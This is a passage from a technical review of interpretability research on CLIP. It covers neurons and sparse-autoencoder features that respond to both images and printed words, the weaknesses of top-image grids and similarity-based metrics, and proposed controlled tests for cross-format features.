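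Later work found similar associations by studying CLIP's output rather than its neurons. *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (2024) retrieved the portraits that CLIP matched most closely with words from ten categories of bias, and found that the model associates Middle Eastern men with terrorism. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), an audit of a public collection of captioned images, cites research in which CLIP linked "homemaker" with Indian women and "CEO" with white men.

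### Concepts without a neuron of their own

Most of the people CLIP can recognize do not have their own neuron. Jennifer Aniston activates a neuron for the television series *Friends*, and combinations of related neurons represent many others. Models differ in which concepts have their own neuron. Every model that Goh and colleagues examined had one for Australia, but some had none for the United Kingdom, and a Europe neuron seemed to take its place in those models. A neuron for a broad concept does not always respond to narrower concepts within it. The general United States neuron usually does not respond to the names of American cities, which activate neurons for smaller regions such as the West Coast.

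*Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) found that single neurons in CLIP's vision transformers, too, correspond to several, often unrelated, concepts. When OpenAI's researchers ran their own photographs through CLIP, the model often recognized San Francisco, and sometimes even the neighbourhood. But they found no San Francisco neuron, and the concept did not break down into neurons for "California" and "city" either. They suspected that CLIP stores the concept as a direction across many neurons, or in some more complicated form.

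## What sparse autoencoders have found in CLIP's image encoder

If CLIP stores a concept such as San Francisco as a direction across many neurons, a sparse autoencoder may recover that direction as a single feature. One of the earliest autoencoders for CLIP, from 2024, has 65,536 features for the class token at a late layer of ViT-L/14. On average, 26 of them fire for an ImageNet photograph, and together they explain 86 per cent of the variance. The autoencoder has features for France, the First World War, rain and taxidermy. Most MLP neurons in the same model are polysemantic, and the images that most strongly activate a neuron typically show three or four unrelated things. Goh and colleagues judged most of the neurons they studied interpretable, but those neurons were in the last layer of a convolutional CLIP, so the two results do not conflict.

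The great majority of the dictionary's features fire rarely, weakly and for no discernible reason. Their encoder directions are nearly identical, so they are effectively one feature copied many times, and the dictionary has fewer distinct features than its size suggests. In a version with a quarter as many features, one image activated 6,458 of them (39 per cent), although the average image still activated about 26.

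Later autoencoders cover other models, layers and tokens. *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* introduces PatchSAE, which works on every token. *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) compares CLIP with DINOv2, a vision model trained without captions. *From What to How* (Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues, 2025) examines which features CLIP's output depends on, and *Beyond Semantics* (Ro, Choi and Kim, 2026) examines how much of the image a feature draws on. All the autoencoders in the table were trained on ImageNet-1k, which has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

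| Autoencoder | CLIP model | Layer | Tokens | Features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-token autoencoder of 2024 | ViT-L/14 | a late layer | class token | 65,536 |
| PatchSAE | ViT-B/16 | 11 of 12 | all | 49,152 |
| Stevens and colleagues | ViT-B/16 | 11 of 12 | patches | 24,576 |
| Dreyer and colleagues | ViT-B/32, B/16, L/14, H/14 | last | class token | 30,000 |
| Joseph and colleagues (*Prisma*) | ViT-B/32 | all 12 | class token, patches or both | 49,152 |
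| Ro and colleagues | ViT-B/16, L/14, L/14 at 336 pixels | last | patches | 24,576 or 32,768 |

### Countries, crashes and hens

The best-controlled example is a Brazil feature. Stevens and colleagues found that it fires for Rio de Janeiro's cityscape, the Brazilian flag and the wave-patterned pavement at Copacabana, but not for the Argentine flag or Machu Picchu. Comparing the two flags, as the second condition requires, rules out a general flag detector, though a single foreign flag is little evidence of how often the feature fires wrongly. Similarly, a Germany feature fires for the Brandenburg Gate, the national team's kit and Oktoberfest, but not for other European landmarks or sporting events.

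Both features respond to a broad theme across photographs and symbols. A country has no single appearance, so a theme is probably the most one could expect. Neither example includes the country's printed name, so they don't show whether the features also respond to text in images.

A third feature fires for both photographs and cartoons of car and plane crashes. Stevens and colleagues take it as evidence of an abstract concept of an accident that does not depend on visual style, but the feature also fires for damaged metal in general. A response to crumpled surfaces would explain why it fires for the photographs, and perhaps for the cartoons too if the artist drew the dents. Testing the feature on a photograph of a scrapyard and one of a collision with no visible damage would help separate the two explanations.

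Stevens and colleagues looked for counterparts in an autoencoder trained on DINOv2. The closest match to the Brazil feature fired for the Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet images that activated it most were of lamps. The closest match to the accident feature missed some of the crashes. This suggests a real difference between the models, but the researchers searched only one DINOv2 autoencoder, by eye, and another might contain a better match.

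PatchSAE also separates a picture's subject from the way it is depicted. *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* compares two pictures of hens that differ in style and background. One feature fires on the bird in both pictures. Others fire on only one, in response to a detail such as the colour yellow or a net. The hen feature therefore still fires when the style and background change, but this example doesn't show whether it would also respond to a logo or a written word.

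### Pictures and printed words

The Italy feature in the 2024 autoencoder fires for Italian places, for Italian writing and for a photograph of a dog with a watermarked web address ending in ".it". The feature seems to respond to Italy in both photographs and text, but the dog is weaker evidence for this than it looks. We can't tell from a class-token feature's activation whether the watermark or something else in the picture caused it. Even if the watermark did, the feature might respond to Italy, to web addresses or to the letters "it". Putting ".fr" and ".de" on the same photograph would narrow this down.

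Feature visualization of a tennis feature in the same dictionary produced rackets, balls, wristbands and the letters "ATP", the abbreviation of the Association of Tennis Professionals. The letters therefore probably contribute to the activation, but perhaps only when they appear alongside rackets and balls, as on the banners around a court. An image of a plain card with "ATP" on it would show whether the letters activate the feature on their own, and a card with "tennis" would show whether it also responds to the name of the sport.

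PatchSAE comes closest to the dog feature of the opening example. *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* shows seven features that fire for both text and images of one concept: blue, tooth, cupcake, mouse, good, Christmas and greetings. These features are not all the same kind of evidence:

- **Blue, tooth, cupcake and Christmas** each have an obvious picture to go with the word, so these are the best candidates for cross-format features.
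- **Mouse** refers to a cartoon character. The feature could follow that character, or a broader theme of animated films. The 2024 dictionary has a feature for Disney as a whole.
- **Greetings** covers "hello" and "welcome". The two words have little spelling in common, so the feature seems to follow meaning, but mainly within rendered text, since a greeting has no standard appearance.

An eighth feature detects the printed word "MILK". On that evidence alone, it is a lexical feature. It would have to fire for an unlabelled glass of milk to count as a feature for the concept, and not fire for the word "SILK" to count as a detector of this specific word.

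The paper shows only a few strongly activating images for each feature, so it does not measure when a feature fails to respond to its concept or whether it responds to other words. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) has the same limit. Its top images for a dog feature and a cat feature include photographs, abstract logos and written words.

### Logos, watermarks and the letter O

Dreyer and colleagues searched for unexpected features. For each feature, they took the images that activated it most, averaged their embeddings in a second, smaller CLIP model, and compared the average with the class names in ImageNet-21k, a much larger version of ImageNet. They then picked out features that fired strongly but matched none of the names well.

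In ViT-L/14, this search found features for car logos, electronics brands, watermarks, image captions and the shape shared by the letter O and the digit 0. The last three are lexical features. The watermark and caption features respond to the presence and placement of text, and the O/0 feature responds to the shape whether it is a letter or a digit. The car-logo feature is harder to classify. It responds to a class of symbols, which is a loose theme within one format. It would be cross-format only if it also fired for the makers' printed names or for cars without a visible badge.

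The search also found a feature for clip art and one for computer-game graphics. Unlike cross-format features, these respond to a way of drawing, regardless of what is drawn. Joseph and colleagues also report a feature for images with words placed on them. A dictionary can thus represent an image's concept and format with separate features.

### Counting features

Dreyer and colleagues also report how many features and distinct concepts they found, which most of this literature does not. Of the 30,000 features for ViT-L/14, 17,455 fired for at least 20 images. When the researchers gave each feature its best-matching class name, they obtained 5,363 different names. They obtained fewer than 500 for the directions found by principal component analysis, a standard method that yields no more directions than the space has dimensions. The largest model, ViT-H/14, had over 20 per cent more distinct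 concepts than ViT-B/16.

None of these numbers is a count of cross-format features. A name based on an average embedding does not show whether the images behind it were all photographs. Most of the 17,455 features also had low "clarity", a measure of how similar a feature's top images look. Clarity and activation strength correlated at 0.75, which suggests that many weak features are noise. But clarity is a poor guide to cross-format features, because a feature whose top images include a photograph of a dog, a cartoon dog and the word "dog" would tend to score lower than one that responds only to photographs of dogs.

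### From activation to output

A feature may fire strongly without affecting what CLIP reports. To measure its effect, Dreyer and colleagues start from $y$, the cosine similarity between the image embedding and the embedding $v$ of a caption. The attribution $R_j$ of feature $j$ is the amount by which $y$ would fall if the feature's activation $a_j$ were zero. They estimate it from the gradient, which gives the values for all features in one backward pass:

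$$R_j = y - y\big|_{a_j=0} \approx a_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}.$$

Leaving out CLIP's final normalization and projection, and writing $d_j$ for the feature's direction, with $d_j$ and $v$ both of length one, this becomes

$$R_j \approx \frac{a_j}{\lVert x\rVert}\left(d_j\cdot v \;-\; y\,\frac{d_j\cdot x}{\lVert x\rVert}\right).$$

The first term in the bracket measures how well the feature's direction matches the caption. An older technique, the logit lens, uses only this term. The second term corrects for the image embedding's own direction, since lengthening a vector doesn't change its cosine similarity to anything. The factor in front accounts for how much of the embedding the feature makes up.

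Suppose a photograph activates a car feature at 4 and a logo feature at 1, their directions are perpendicular, and their dot products with the caption "a car" are 0.6 and 0.4. Then $y = (4 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.4)/\sqrt{17} = 0.68$. The formula gives the logo an attribution of 0.06, which is reasonably close to the 0.08 that $y$ would drop, to 0.60, if the logo feature were removed. If the logo feature had an activation of 3, removing it would lower $y$ from 0.72 to 0.60, but the formula would give −0.02, which has the wrong sign. The gradient describes the effect of small changes, so it is least reliable for a feature that dominates the embedding.

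Dreyer and colleagues checked the estimates on real images, 50 from each of 100 classes, by setting the ten features with the highest attributions to zero, one after another. The score fell much faster than when they removed active features at random, and faster than when they removed the most active features first. In the two largest models, the most active feature sometimes contributed nothing to the score or lowered it. The images that activate a feature most therefore show what it responds to, but not whether CLIP relies on it.

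The researchers then used attributions to look for mistakes in ViT-B/16. They searched a fifth of ImageNet's training images for pictures that scored high for the name of a class they didn't belong to, and flagged any feature whose attribution was more than three standard deviations above its average for that class. They checked the results by hand and found 232 cases. In 76, the class name had two meanings, such as "crane", and 78 involved compound nouns, such as "Egyptian cat". Another 57 came from misleading correlations in the data and 21 from text in the picture. These 21 cases show that CLIP's output depends on features that respond to text, but because the search covered only errors, it would miss a feature that correctly links the word "violin" to the instrument unless that feature led to a wrong answer.

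### How the layer and token change the result

For *Prisma*, Joseph and colleagues trained separate autoencoders on every layer of ViT-B/32. The share of features that ever fire changes with depth, in opposite directions for the class token and the patches. The table gives this share for some of the layers, numbered 0 to 11, in autoencoders with an L1 penalty.

| Layer | Class token | Patch tokens |
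|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 100% |
| 4 | 16% | 100% |
| 7 | 52% | 100% |
| 9 | 94% | 85% |
| 11 | 100% | 56% |

Joseph and colleagues conclude that information moves from the patches to the class token as the image passes through the network. The trend for patches is not entirely smooth, because the share is 45 per cent at layer 1 and returns to 100 per cent at layer 10, where the autoencoder had a much stronger penalty. An autoencoder on the class token of an early layer can hardly contain any kind of dog feature, because the token still holds little information about the image.

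The content of the features also changes with depth. In *VisualScratchpad*, early layers of a ViT-L represent colours and simple textures, middle layers represent objects, and late layers represent whole scenes. PatchSAE shows the same progression on a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge. The strongest features respond to a triangular shape at layers 5 and 8, and to the bridge at layer 11. A photograph of a bridge and the printed word "bridge" have no shape in common, so the later layers are a better place to look for a feature that responds to both.

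The number of active features is another obstacle. In the *Prisma* autoencoders with an L1 penalty, most layers needed 750 to 1,000 active features per patch token, whereas comparable autoencoders for the small language model GPT-2 need 12 to 74. Joseph and colleagues still found polysemantic features when they used TopK to limit the number to 64 or 128. They suggest that images may contain more information per token than text, or that training methods borrowed from language models do not suit vision. A feature that fires for a dog and for the word "dog" may be one of hundreds active on the same patch.

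Ro and colleagues ask whether a "dog" feature, as in the opening example, responds to the whole animal or only to a local texture such as fur. Their Contextual Dependency Score uses two overlapping crops of an image, shifted by one patch. The pixels in the overlap are identical, and only their position and surroundings differ. They record where a feature fires in each crop and calculate how far its activation has moved, as a fraction of the overlap's diagonal. They average this over the five images that activate the feature most.

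Most features have a low score, which means they stay on the same content. For ViT-B/16, the researchers classify features that score above 0.14 as global and those below it as local. The overlap is 13 patches wide, with a diagonal of 18.4, so a global feature's activation moves by more than 2.6 patches on average, even after correcting for the image's one-patch shift.

Global features fire mainly on outlier tokens, a small set of patch tokens with unusually large values that often lie in plain background. In ViT-L/14, the global group's average activation was 172 on outlier tokens and 3 on all others. A map of a global feature's activation therefore may not show which part of the image the feature responds to. On a card with the word "dog", for example, a global feature might fire on an empty corner, because the token there may hold information from the whole image. If a local feature's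 map coincides with the letters, that is much better evidence that the letters matter.

When Ro and colleagues removed the local features from ViT-B/16, a simple classifier's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 74.8 to 64.9 per cent, while removing the global ones raised it slightly, to 75.5. In the 336-pixel version of ViT-L/14, removing either group raised accuracy. The experiments did not compare photographs with printed words, and whether a feature is local or global does not determine which of these it responds to. A local feature can detect fur or letters, and a global one need not represent an abstract concept.

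### What ImageNet photographs leave out

An autoencoder trained on ImageNet may have no feature for a printed word even if CLIP represents that word well. It learns a direction only if doing so reduces its loss on the training images. ImageNet contains some text, on packaging, signs and watermarks, but few pictures whose main subject is a word. *Prisma*'s class-token autoencoders were trained on a single pass through ImageNet in batches of 4,096, which makes about 313 updates. If the printed word "violin" appeared in five photographs, it could affect at most five of those updates.

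Researchers name features from the images that activate them most, which can also mislead when a dataset has few images of the concept. The top images for an Italy feature include many ambulances, and those for a Harry Potter feature include many bridges, probably because ImageNet has an ambulance class and several bridge classes but few pictures of Italy or Hogwarts. Using other datasets can help. *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* applied PatchSAE to datasets of flowers, pets and food without retraining it. A feature for hockey and skating activated on a food photograph with a hockey game in the background and on another with a video-game character on roller skates. In the flower and pet datasets, which had no suitable images, the feature's average activation was low and its top images made little sense.

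CLIP's performance is another hint that something is missing. When the same paper replaced the class token's activations in a ViT-L/14 with the autoencoder's reconstruction, CLIP's contrastive loss on ImageNet fell from 1.86 to 1.70. Joseph and colleagues saw a smaller improvement in ViT-B/32 and suggest that the autoencoder removes noise. It may also remove information that CLIP needs for the wider range of images on the web but that makes it worse at classifying ImageNet photographs. This could include information CLIP uses to read unusual words. Training autoencoders on more varied images would be one way to test this. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared autoencoders trained on images from CC3M, a collection of captioned images from the web, with others trained on its captions. Each kind performed best on the type of data it was trained on.

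A narrow training set can also make a feature look more unified than CLIP's own representation. Suppose CLIP represents a milk carton and the printed word "milk" as two perpendicular directions, and every carton in the training set carries the word. An autoencoder with a separate feature for each, both with an activation of 1, has an L1 penalty proportional to 2. A single feature pointing halfway between the two directions reconstructs the same vector with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, which lowers the penalty to about 1.41, so training favours the merged feature. This feature has an activation of about 0.71 for a card showing only the word, and the same for a carton without a label. It would look like a cross-format feature, although the link between word and object would come from the autoencoder's training photographs, not from CLIP.

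## How to test whether a feature follows the concept

Most of the evidence for cross-format features in CLIP consists of grids of top-activating images. For the dog feature in the opening example, the grid might contain photographs, a cartoon and a card with the word "dog". This would show that the feature can fire on all three formats, but not how many drawings of dogs it misses or whether it also fires on the word "fog".

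### Why a grid of top images is weak evidence

A feature's strongest activations may be untypical, as with the "East Africa" neuron, and a grid shows only those. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) showed people the 16 images that activated each feature most, out of about 1.3 million. A feature that fires for 1 per cent of the 1.3 million fires for about 13,000 images, so its grid shows about one in 800 of them. One remedy, used in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), is to show images from the 75th, 50th and 25th percentiles of activation next to the strongest ones.

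Researchers also choose which features to show. If one feature in 10,000 responded by coincidence to both the look of an object and letter shapes from its name, a dictionary of 49,152 features would contain about five of these, enough to fill a figure in a paper. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) measured a related effect with an untrained autoencoder. The best match between its features and human labels improved steadily as they enlarged the dictionary from 128 to 4,096 features, because a larger dictionary contains more chance matches.

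The third weakness is the choice of label. Several names usually fit a small grid of images, and a person who hopes to find a concept will tend to choose the most interesting one. Klotz and colleagues matched one feature to the label "sports ball", but the feature's top four images are all tennis scenes, and one has no visible ball. For the label "orange upperparts", three of the top four images show birds with orange underparts. The researchers could spot these errors because people had already annotated the images, but most work on CLIP features has no such annotations.

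### Clarity and monosemanticity

Two scores replace human inspection of the grid. Both compare images using a second vision model, which turns each image $i$ into an embedding $e_i$. We write $s_{ij}$ for the cosine similarity of $e_i$ and $e_j$.

The Clarity Score, which *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) introduced, is the average similarity over all pairs of a feature's $n$ top images:

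$$\text{Clarity} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} s_{ij}.$$

The monosemanticity score of Pach and colleagues avoids a fixed number of top images. It uses a large collection and gives each pair a weight that depends on how strongly both images activate the feature:

$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{i<j}\tilde a_i\,\tilde a_j\,s_{ij}}{\sum_{i<j}\tilde a_i\,\tilde a_j}, \qquad \tilde a_i = \frac{a_i-\min a}{\max a-\min a}.$$

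The second formula rescales the activations $a_i$ to run from 0 to 1. In an invented example, three images have rescaled activations of 1, 0.5 and 0.1. The first two have a similarity of 0.9, and the third has a similarity of 0.2 to each of them. The plain average is 0.43, but the weighted score is $(0.45+0.02+0.01)/0.65 = 0.74$, because the third image hardly activates the feature.

Pach and colleagues compared the score with human judgement in a study of 71 Mechanical Turk workers. Each of 1,000 questions showed the top 16 images for each of two units side by side and asked which set "looks more similar and focused on the same thing". Three workers answered each question, and the majority decided. The pairs were spread evenly over the range of score differences, and the majority chose the higher-scoring unit in 82.8 per cent of cases. That share was 56.6 per cent, little better than guessing,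 when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, and 100 per cent when they differed by more than 0.8.

Pach and colleagues then applied the score to autoencoders for a ViT-L/14, with DINOv2 as the judge. The table gives results for the last layer and for Matryoshka autoencoders, which train several nested dictionaries at once so that the first features alone must give a rough reconstruction. The averages come from an earlier version of the paper.

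| Expansion factor | Highest score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| original neurons | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| 8 | 0.93 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.91 | 0.19 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 0.13 |

Even when the dictionary had no more features than the layer has dimensions, about 90 per cent of the features scored higher than the original neurons, so sparse coding raises the score without a larger dictionary. Scores across the dictionary improve up to an expansion factor of 4 and then decline. Wider dictionaries continue to gain high-scoring features, but these make up a smaller share of the total.

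Stricter sparsity also raises the average monosemanticity score, but the autoencoder then explains less of the variance. When Pach and colleagues allowed 50 active features per image, it explained 74.9 per cent. With one active feature, the score was far higher, but the autoencoder explained 31.3 per cent. They settled on 20 active features, which explained 66.8 per cent.

The lowest and highest scores in the table need some caution. A neuron in the original layer takes positive and negative values, so rescaling gives a typical image a middling weight instead of zero. Nearly all pairs of images then count about equally, and the score approaches the average similarity of any two ImageNet images, whatever the neuron responds to most strongly. This would explain why the original neurons' scores differ so little, with a standard deviation of about 0.0003. The jump from 0.01 to 0.82 therefore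 probably exaggerates the benefit of the autoencoder. At the high end, a feature that fires for only two near-identical photographs scores close to 1. A very wide dictionary has many rare features, so a perfect top score is easy to reach.

### Why similarity undervalues cross-format features

The formula for Clarity shows how much a cross-format feature loses because its top images look different from one another. Take a feature whose top images are eight photographs and eight pictures of the word, with an invented similarity of 0.8 within a format and 0.4 across formats. There are 56 pairs within a format and 64 across, so the average over all 120 is

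$$\frac{56\times 0.8 + 64\times 0.4}{120} = 0.59.$$

A feature that fires only for the photographs would score 0.8. The monosemanticity score has the same bias. It improves as the feature's response to the words weakens, from 0.61 when the words activate the feature half as strongly as the photographs do to 0.8 when they don't activate it at all.

A low score also doesn't distinguish a cross-format feature from a polysemantic one. A feature that responds to both dogs and an unrelated set of shop signs could have the same similarities and would also score 0.59. The SemanticLens paper acknowledges that Clarity is low for abstract concepts whose examples look unrelated. It also proposes a measure of polysemanticity, which sorts a feature's top images into two clusters and subtracts the similarity of the clusters from 1. In the cross-format example, the clusters would be the photographs and the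 words, whose summed embeddings have a similarity of 0.48. The polysemanticity would therefore be 0.52, which counts against the feature even though it responds to one concept throughout.

The user study cannot show whether the monosemanticity score suits cross-format features, because its question also favors images that look alike. Sixteen photographs of dogs "look more similar" than eight photographs of dogs and eight printed words. ImageNet also contains few pictures of words, so the workers would seldom have faced such a choice.

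### Judging CLIP by CLIP

A judge that can read could place the printed word near the photograph, but this would not solve the problem, because the score depends on the judge. Suppose this judge gives pairs across formats a similarity of 0.6, while a judge that sees only shapes and textures gives them 0.1. The same 16 images would score 0.69 with the first judge and 0.43 with the second.

*Sparse CLIP* uses OpenAI's CLIP image encoder to evaluate features in other CLIP models, and Dreyer and colleagues use a smaller CLIP model to name theirs. Either evaluating model may share the errors of the model under study. If both classify an apple with an "iPod" label as an iPod, a feature that only detects the label will appear to fire for a coherent set of devices. The test would also be circular, because it would rely on CLIP to determine whether CLIP represents words and objects alike. Dreyer and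 colleagues acknowledge that spurious correlations and ambiguous language may affect their naming model.

The choice of judge also changes the scale. In the earlier version of the paper by Pach and colleagues, original neurons averaged 0.0135 with DINOv2 as the judge and 0.48 with CLIP. *Sparse CLIP* reports 0.485 as the average for ImageNet images in general, and 0.519 for one of the *Prisma* autoencoders. So a score of 0.5 from a CLIP judge is close to what arbitrary photographs would produce. The two judges agreed with the human workers about equally well, but that test used photographs.

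Measuring image similarity with DINOv2 avoids relying on a model trained the same way as CLIP, but DINOv2 may score two cards with different words as more alike than a word card and a picture of the object it names. Labels that people assign before anyone looks at the activations avoid both problems.

### A grid of concepts and formats

A more direct test checks whether the feature has a high hit rate $h_f$ for the concept in every format and a low false-alarm rate $q_f$ for other concepts in the same format, the two conditions from the section on neurons. The researcher first writes down the concept and chooses an activation threshold using images outside the test set. The test set contains many concepts, each as photographs, drawings, logos and printed words. The other concepts should include close associates, such as wolves, cats and leashes for a dog feature. The photographs, drawings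 and logos must contain no lettering, or a response to the word could be mistaken for a response to the picture. For an autoencoder on patch tokens, the feature's maximum activation over the patches is a better summary than its average.

For each format, the difference $D_f = h_f - q_f$ is 1 for perfect separation and 0 for none. The table below shows invented results for three features that could all have produced the same grid, containing dog photographs, a cartoon and the word "dog". Each cell gives the hit rate and the false-alarm rate in per cent.

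| Format | Feature A | Feature B | Feature C |
|---|---|---|---|
| photograph | 95 / 5 | 95 / 25 | 95 / 5 |
| drawing | 85 / 5 | 45 / 10 | 85 / 5 |
| logo | 75 / 5 | 40 / 5 | 75 / 5 |
| printed word | 80 / 5 | 95 / 5 | 95 / 90 |
| average $D_f$ | 79 | 58 | 61 |
| lowest $D_f$ | 70 | 35 | 5 |

Feature C responds to dogs and to almost any printed word. Its average across the four formats is still decent because three of them contain no text, but its failure on text shows in the lowest value. The lowest value is therefore a better summary than the average for a claim about every format. Feature B responds to furry animals in general and misses more than half of the drawings and logos, but it does better than feature A on printed words.

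The false-alarm rates for printed words in the first table came from unrelated words such as "lamp". The next table, whose numbers are also invented, gives the percentage of other control cards that activate each feature.

| Card | Feature A | Feature B | Feature C |
|---|---|---|---|
| similar spelling: "dig", "fog" | 10 | 70 | 90 |
| misspelling: "dgo", "doog" | 35 | 75 | 90 |
| same meaning: "puppy", "hound" | 55 | 0 | 90 |
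| "dog" in Chinese or Arabic | 0 | 0 | 65 |
| blank sign | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Feature B detects letter shapes, since it fires for "fog" but not for "puppy". Feature A does the reverse, which is good evidence that it follows meaning. The misspellings are harder to interpret, because a person can read "doog" as "dog" too. They show how far a word can be misspelled before the feature stops responding, and are most useful when compared with the similar real words.

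If Feature A does not activate on the Chinese and Arabic cards, this is not evidence that it fails to follow the concept, because CLIP seems unable to read those scripts. Activation on these cards would be informative only if it differed between the Chinese word for "dog" and other Chinese words. The blank signs test whether the card itself, with its frame and plain background, activates the feature. All the cards should use the same fonts, sizes and backgrounds.

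The test also needs enough images. If a feature fires for 16 of 20 images of the concept, its hit rate is 80 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 58 to 92 per cent. With 160 of 200, the interval narrows to 74 to 85 per cent. Measuring the false-alarm rate takes even more images when the concept is rare. If dogs appeared in one image out of 1,000, and a feature had a hit rate of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, fewer than 2 per cent of the images that activate it would show a dog.

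### Changing the picture or the feature

The grid shows correlations. In ordinary photographs, dogs often appear with leashes, lawns and owners, and a feature may respond to any of these instead of the dog. Editing one thing in an image is a stronger test. For example, a researcher can change "dog" to "fog" in a photograph of a shop sign, keep the same lettering, and compare the feature's activations before and after.

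A related method, attribution to pixels, estimates how much each region of the image contributes to the activation. The simplest version covers one region at a time. Suppose a photograph of a dog with "dog" on its collar activates a feature at 6. Covering the letters lowers this to 5.5, and covering the animal but not the letters lowers it to 2. The letters can therefore activate the feature without the animal, even though covering them alone has little effect. Because the two cues overlap, covering one while the other remains visible underestimates the covered cue's contribution. Gradients give a faster estimate but, like the attributions of Dreyer and colleagues, are less accurate for large changes.

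These image edits show what activates the feature. To test whether the feature affects CLIP's output, researchers leave the image unchanged and ablate the feature by setting its activation to zero. If the feature works across formats, similarity to the caption "a dog" should fall for photographs, drawings and printed words, and by more than similarity to "a car". If similarity to "a dog" fell from 0.28 to 0.23 for photographs but only from 0.30 to 0.29 for printed words, CLIP would be matching the printed words to the caption mainly through other features. Researchers also ablate other features of similar strength for comparison. They must keep the autoencoder's reconstruction error in place, or the measured change will include the effect of losing whatever the autoencoder failed to capture.

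Amplification means raising the feature's activation instead, for example on a blank image, and checking whether the score for "a dog" goes up. This tests what the feature's direction does, not what makes the feature fire. When Pach and colleagues steered the language model LLaVA this way, they found that a golden-retriever feature could make it mention any kind of dog.

Dreyer and colleagues combined both kinds of test on a CLIP model for skin lesions. They trained a simple classifier on its embeddings to recognize melanoma. According to attributions, two features for red or pink backgrounds lowered the classifier's melanoma score. When the researchers added red colouring to the test images, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5 to 59.9 per cent and accuracy on harmless lesions rose from 68.1 to 82.8 per cent, as expected from the attributions. The edit shows that redness affects the classifier,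 but it does not prove that the effect passes through these two features alone.

### The 2026 evaluations

Klotz and colleagues made image edits into a benchmark for vision autoencoders. They trained autoencoders of four types on the final class token of CLIP ViT-L/14 and of a small DINOv2. The images came from two annotated collections: CUB, with 312 attributes of birds, and COCO, with 80 kinds of object. For each label they chose up to three features that together predicted it best, counting the label as detected if any of them fired. They rated the match by its F1 score,

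$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where the precision $P$ is the share of detections that are correct and the recall $R$ is the share of labelled images that the features detect.

An image-editing model then produced pairs of images that differ in one respect, such as whether a bird's breast is plain or spotted, or whether a street scene contains a car. A classifier and people checked the pairs, leaving 2,933 of birds and 2,534 of scenes. The score is $\Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$, where $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the average change in detection of the attribute that the edit adds, and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is the average change for the one it removes. If changing plain breasts to spotted ones raised detection of spots by 0.5 and lowered detection of plain breasts by 0.4, the score would be 0.9.

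Two baselines, an untrained autoencoder and purely random activations, served as a check on the metrics. For both, the edit score fell almost to zero and the match with human labels clearly dropped, but the monosemanticity score barely changed. The monosemanticity score can still rank individual features by how similar each feature's images are, but its average over a dictionary is poor evidence that training produced meaningful features.

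Larger dictionaries often matched the labels better but responded less well to the edits. For TopK autoencoders trained on birds, the match improved up to 2,048 features, while the edit score peaked early and then fell sharply. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes, but their largest dictionary has 4,096 features, a twelfth of PatchSAE's 49,152, so the advice may not apply to dictionaries trained on broader data.

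*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compares the *Prisma* autoencoders for layers 3, 5, 7 and 9 of ViT-B/32 with random ones of the same design. Some trained features at layers 3 and 9 had a clearer theme, but many at layers 5 and 7 remained ambiguous, and the difference from the random features was "not always sharp". This comparison relied on looking at images and covered only features that fire for less than 0.1 per cent of the data. The paper's main experiments are on language models. In one, an autoencoder with a frozen decoder explained 43 per cent of the variance, against 85 per cent for a fully trained one, yet its single best features predicted labels almost as well (0.67 against 0.72).

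Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues tested whether an explanation of a feature predicts its activations in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026). They cut images into 16 squares and used a model to caption each square. They then gave a language model the captions and activations for five of the images that most activated the feature. The language model proposed a concept and used it to predict the activations for five other top images and five random ones. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. Across 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision model and dataset, this score did not correlate strongly with the monosemanticity score or any other standard metric.

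That study used DINOv2, an ordinary vision transformer and CLIP's relative SigLIP, but not CLIP itself. A small survey supports the new score, with a correlation of 0.62 between the language model's results and people's, but it used only 14 images and the confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87. The method would also work poorly for cross-format features, because its prompt focuses on the textures, shapes and colours in each square, and a photograph and a printed word for the same concept don't share these.

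*Beyond SAEs* (2026) uses six labelled image collections covering objects, scenes, food, textures and facial expressions. The test uses 50 training images to pick the best one or five features for each category, then measures how well they find that category among all the test images. The labels don't record the format, so a feature could score well on dogs without responding to a drawing of a dog or the word "dog". The paper also compares autoencoders trained from different random starting points. The same check would help with cross-format features, since a feature that appears in only one training run may be an accident of that run.

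Defenders of autoencoders can also cite Klotz and colleagues' finding that trained features beat untrained ones by a wide margin when the test uses human labels or controlled edits. If the monosemanticity score doesn't separate the two, the fault is therefore in the metric. They can add that a low prediction score may come from poor captions, as Chiaburu and colleagues concede. But a simple supervised classifier on the same CLIP embeddings matched the labels much better than the features did, so the embeddings contain information about these concepts that the autoencoders did not isolate in a few features.

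## Why CLIP represents a word and a picture of the thing alike

For a single dog feature to fire for a photograph, a logo and a printed word, CLIP's image encoder must give the three images something in common, and the autoencoder must assign that common part to one feature. Even if the encoder uses one direction for dogs in every format, the autoencoder could have a separate feature for each format. The autoencoder can also merge directions that the encoder keeps apart, as in the example of the milk carton and the printed word "milk".

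### How a caption moves an image

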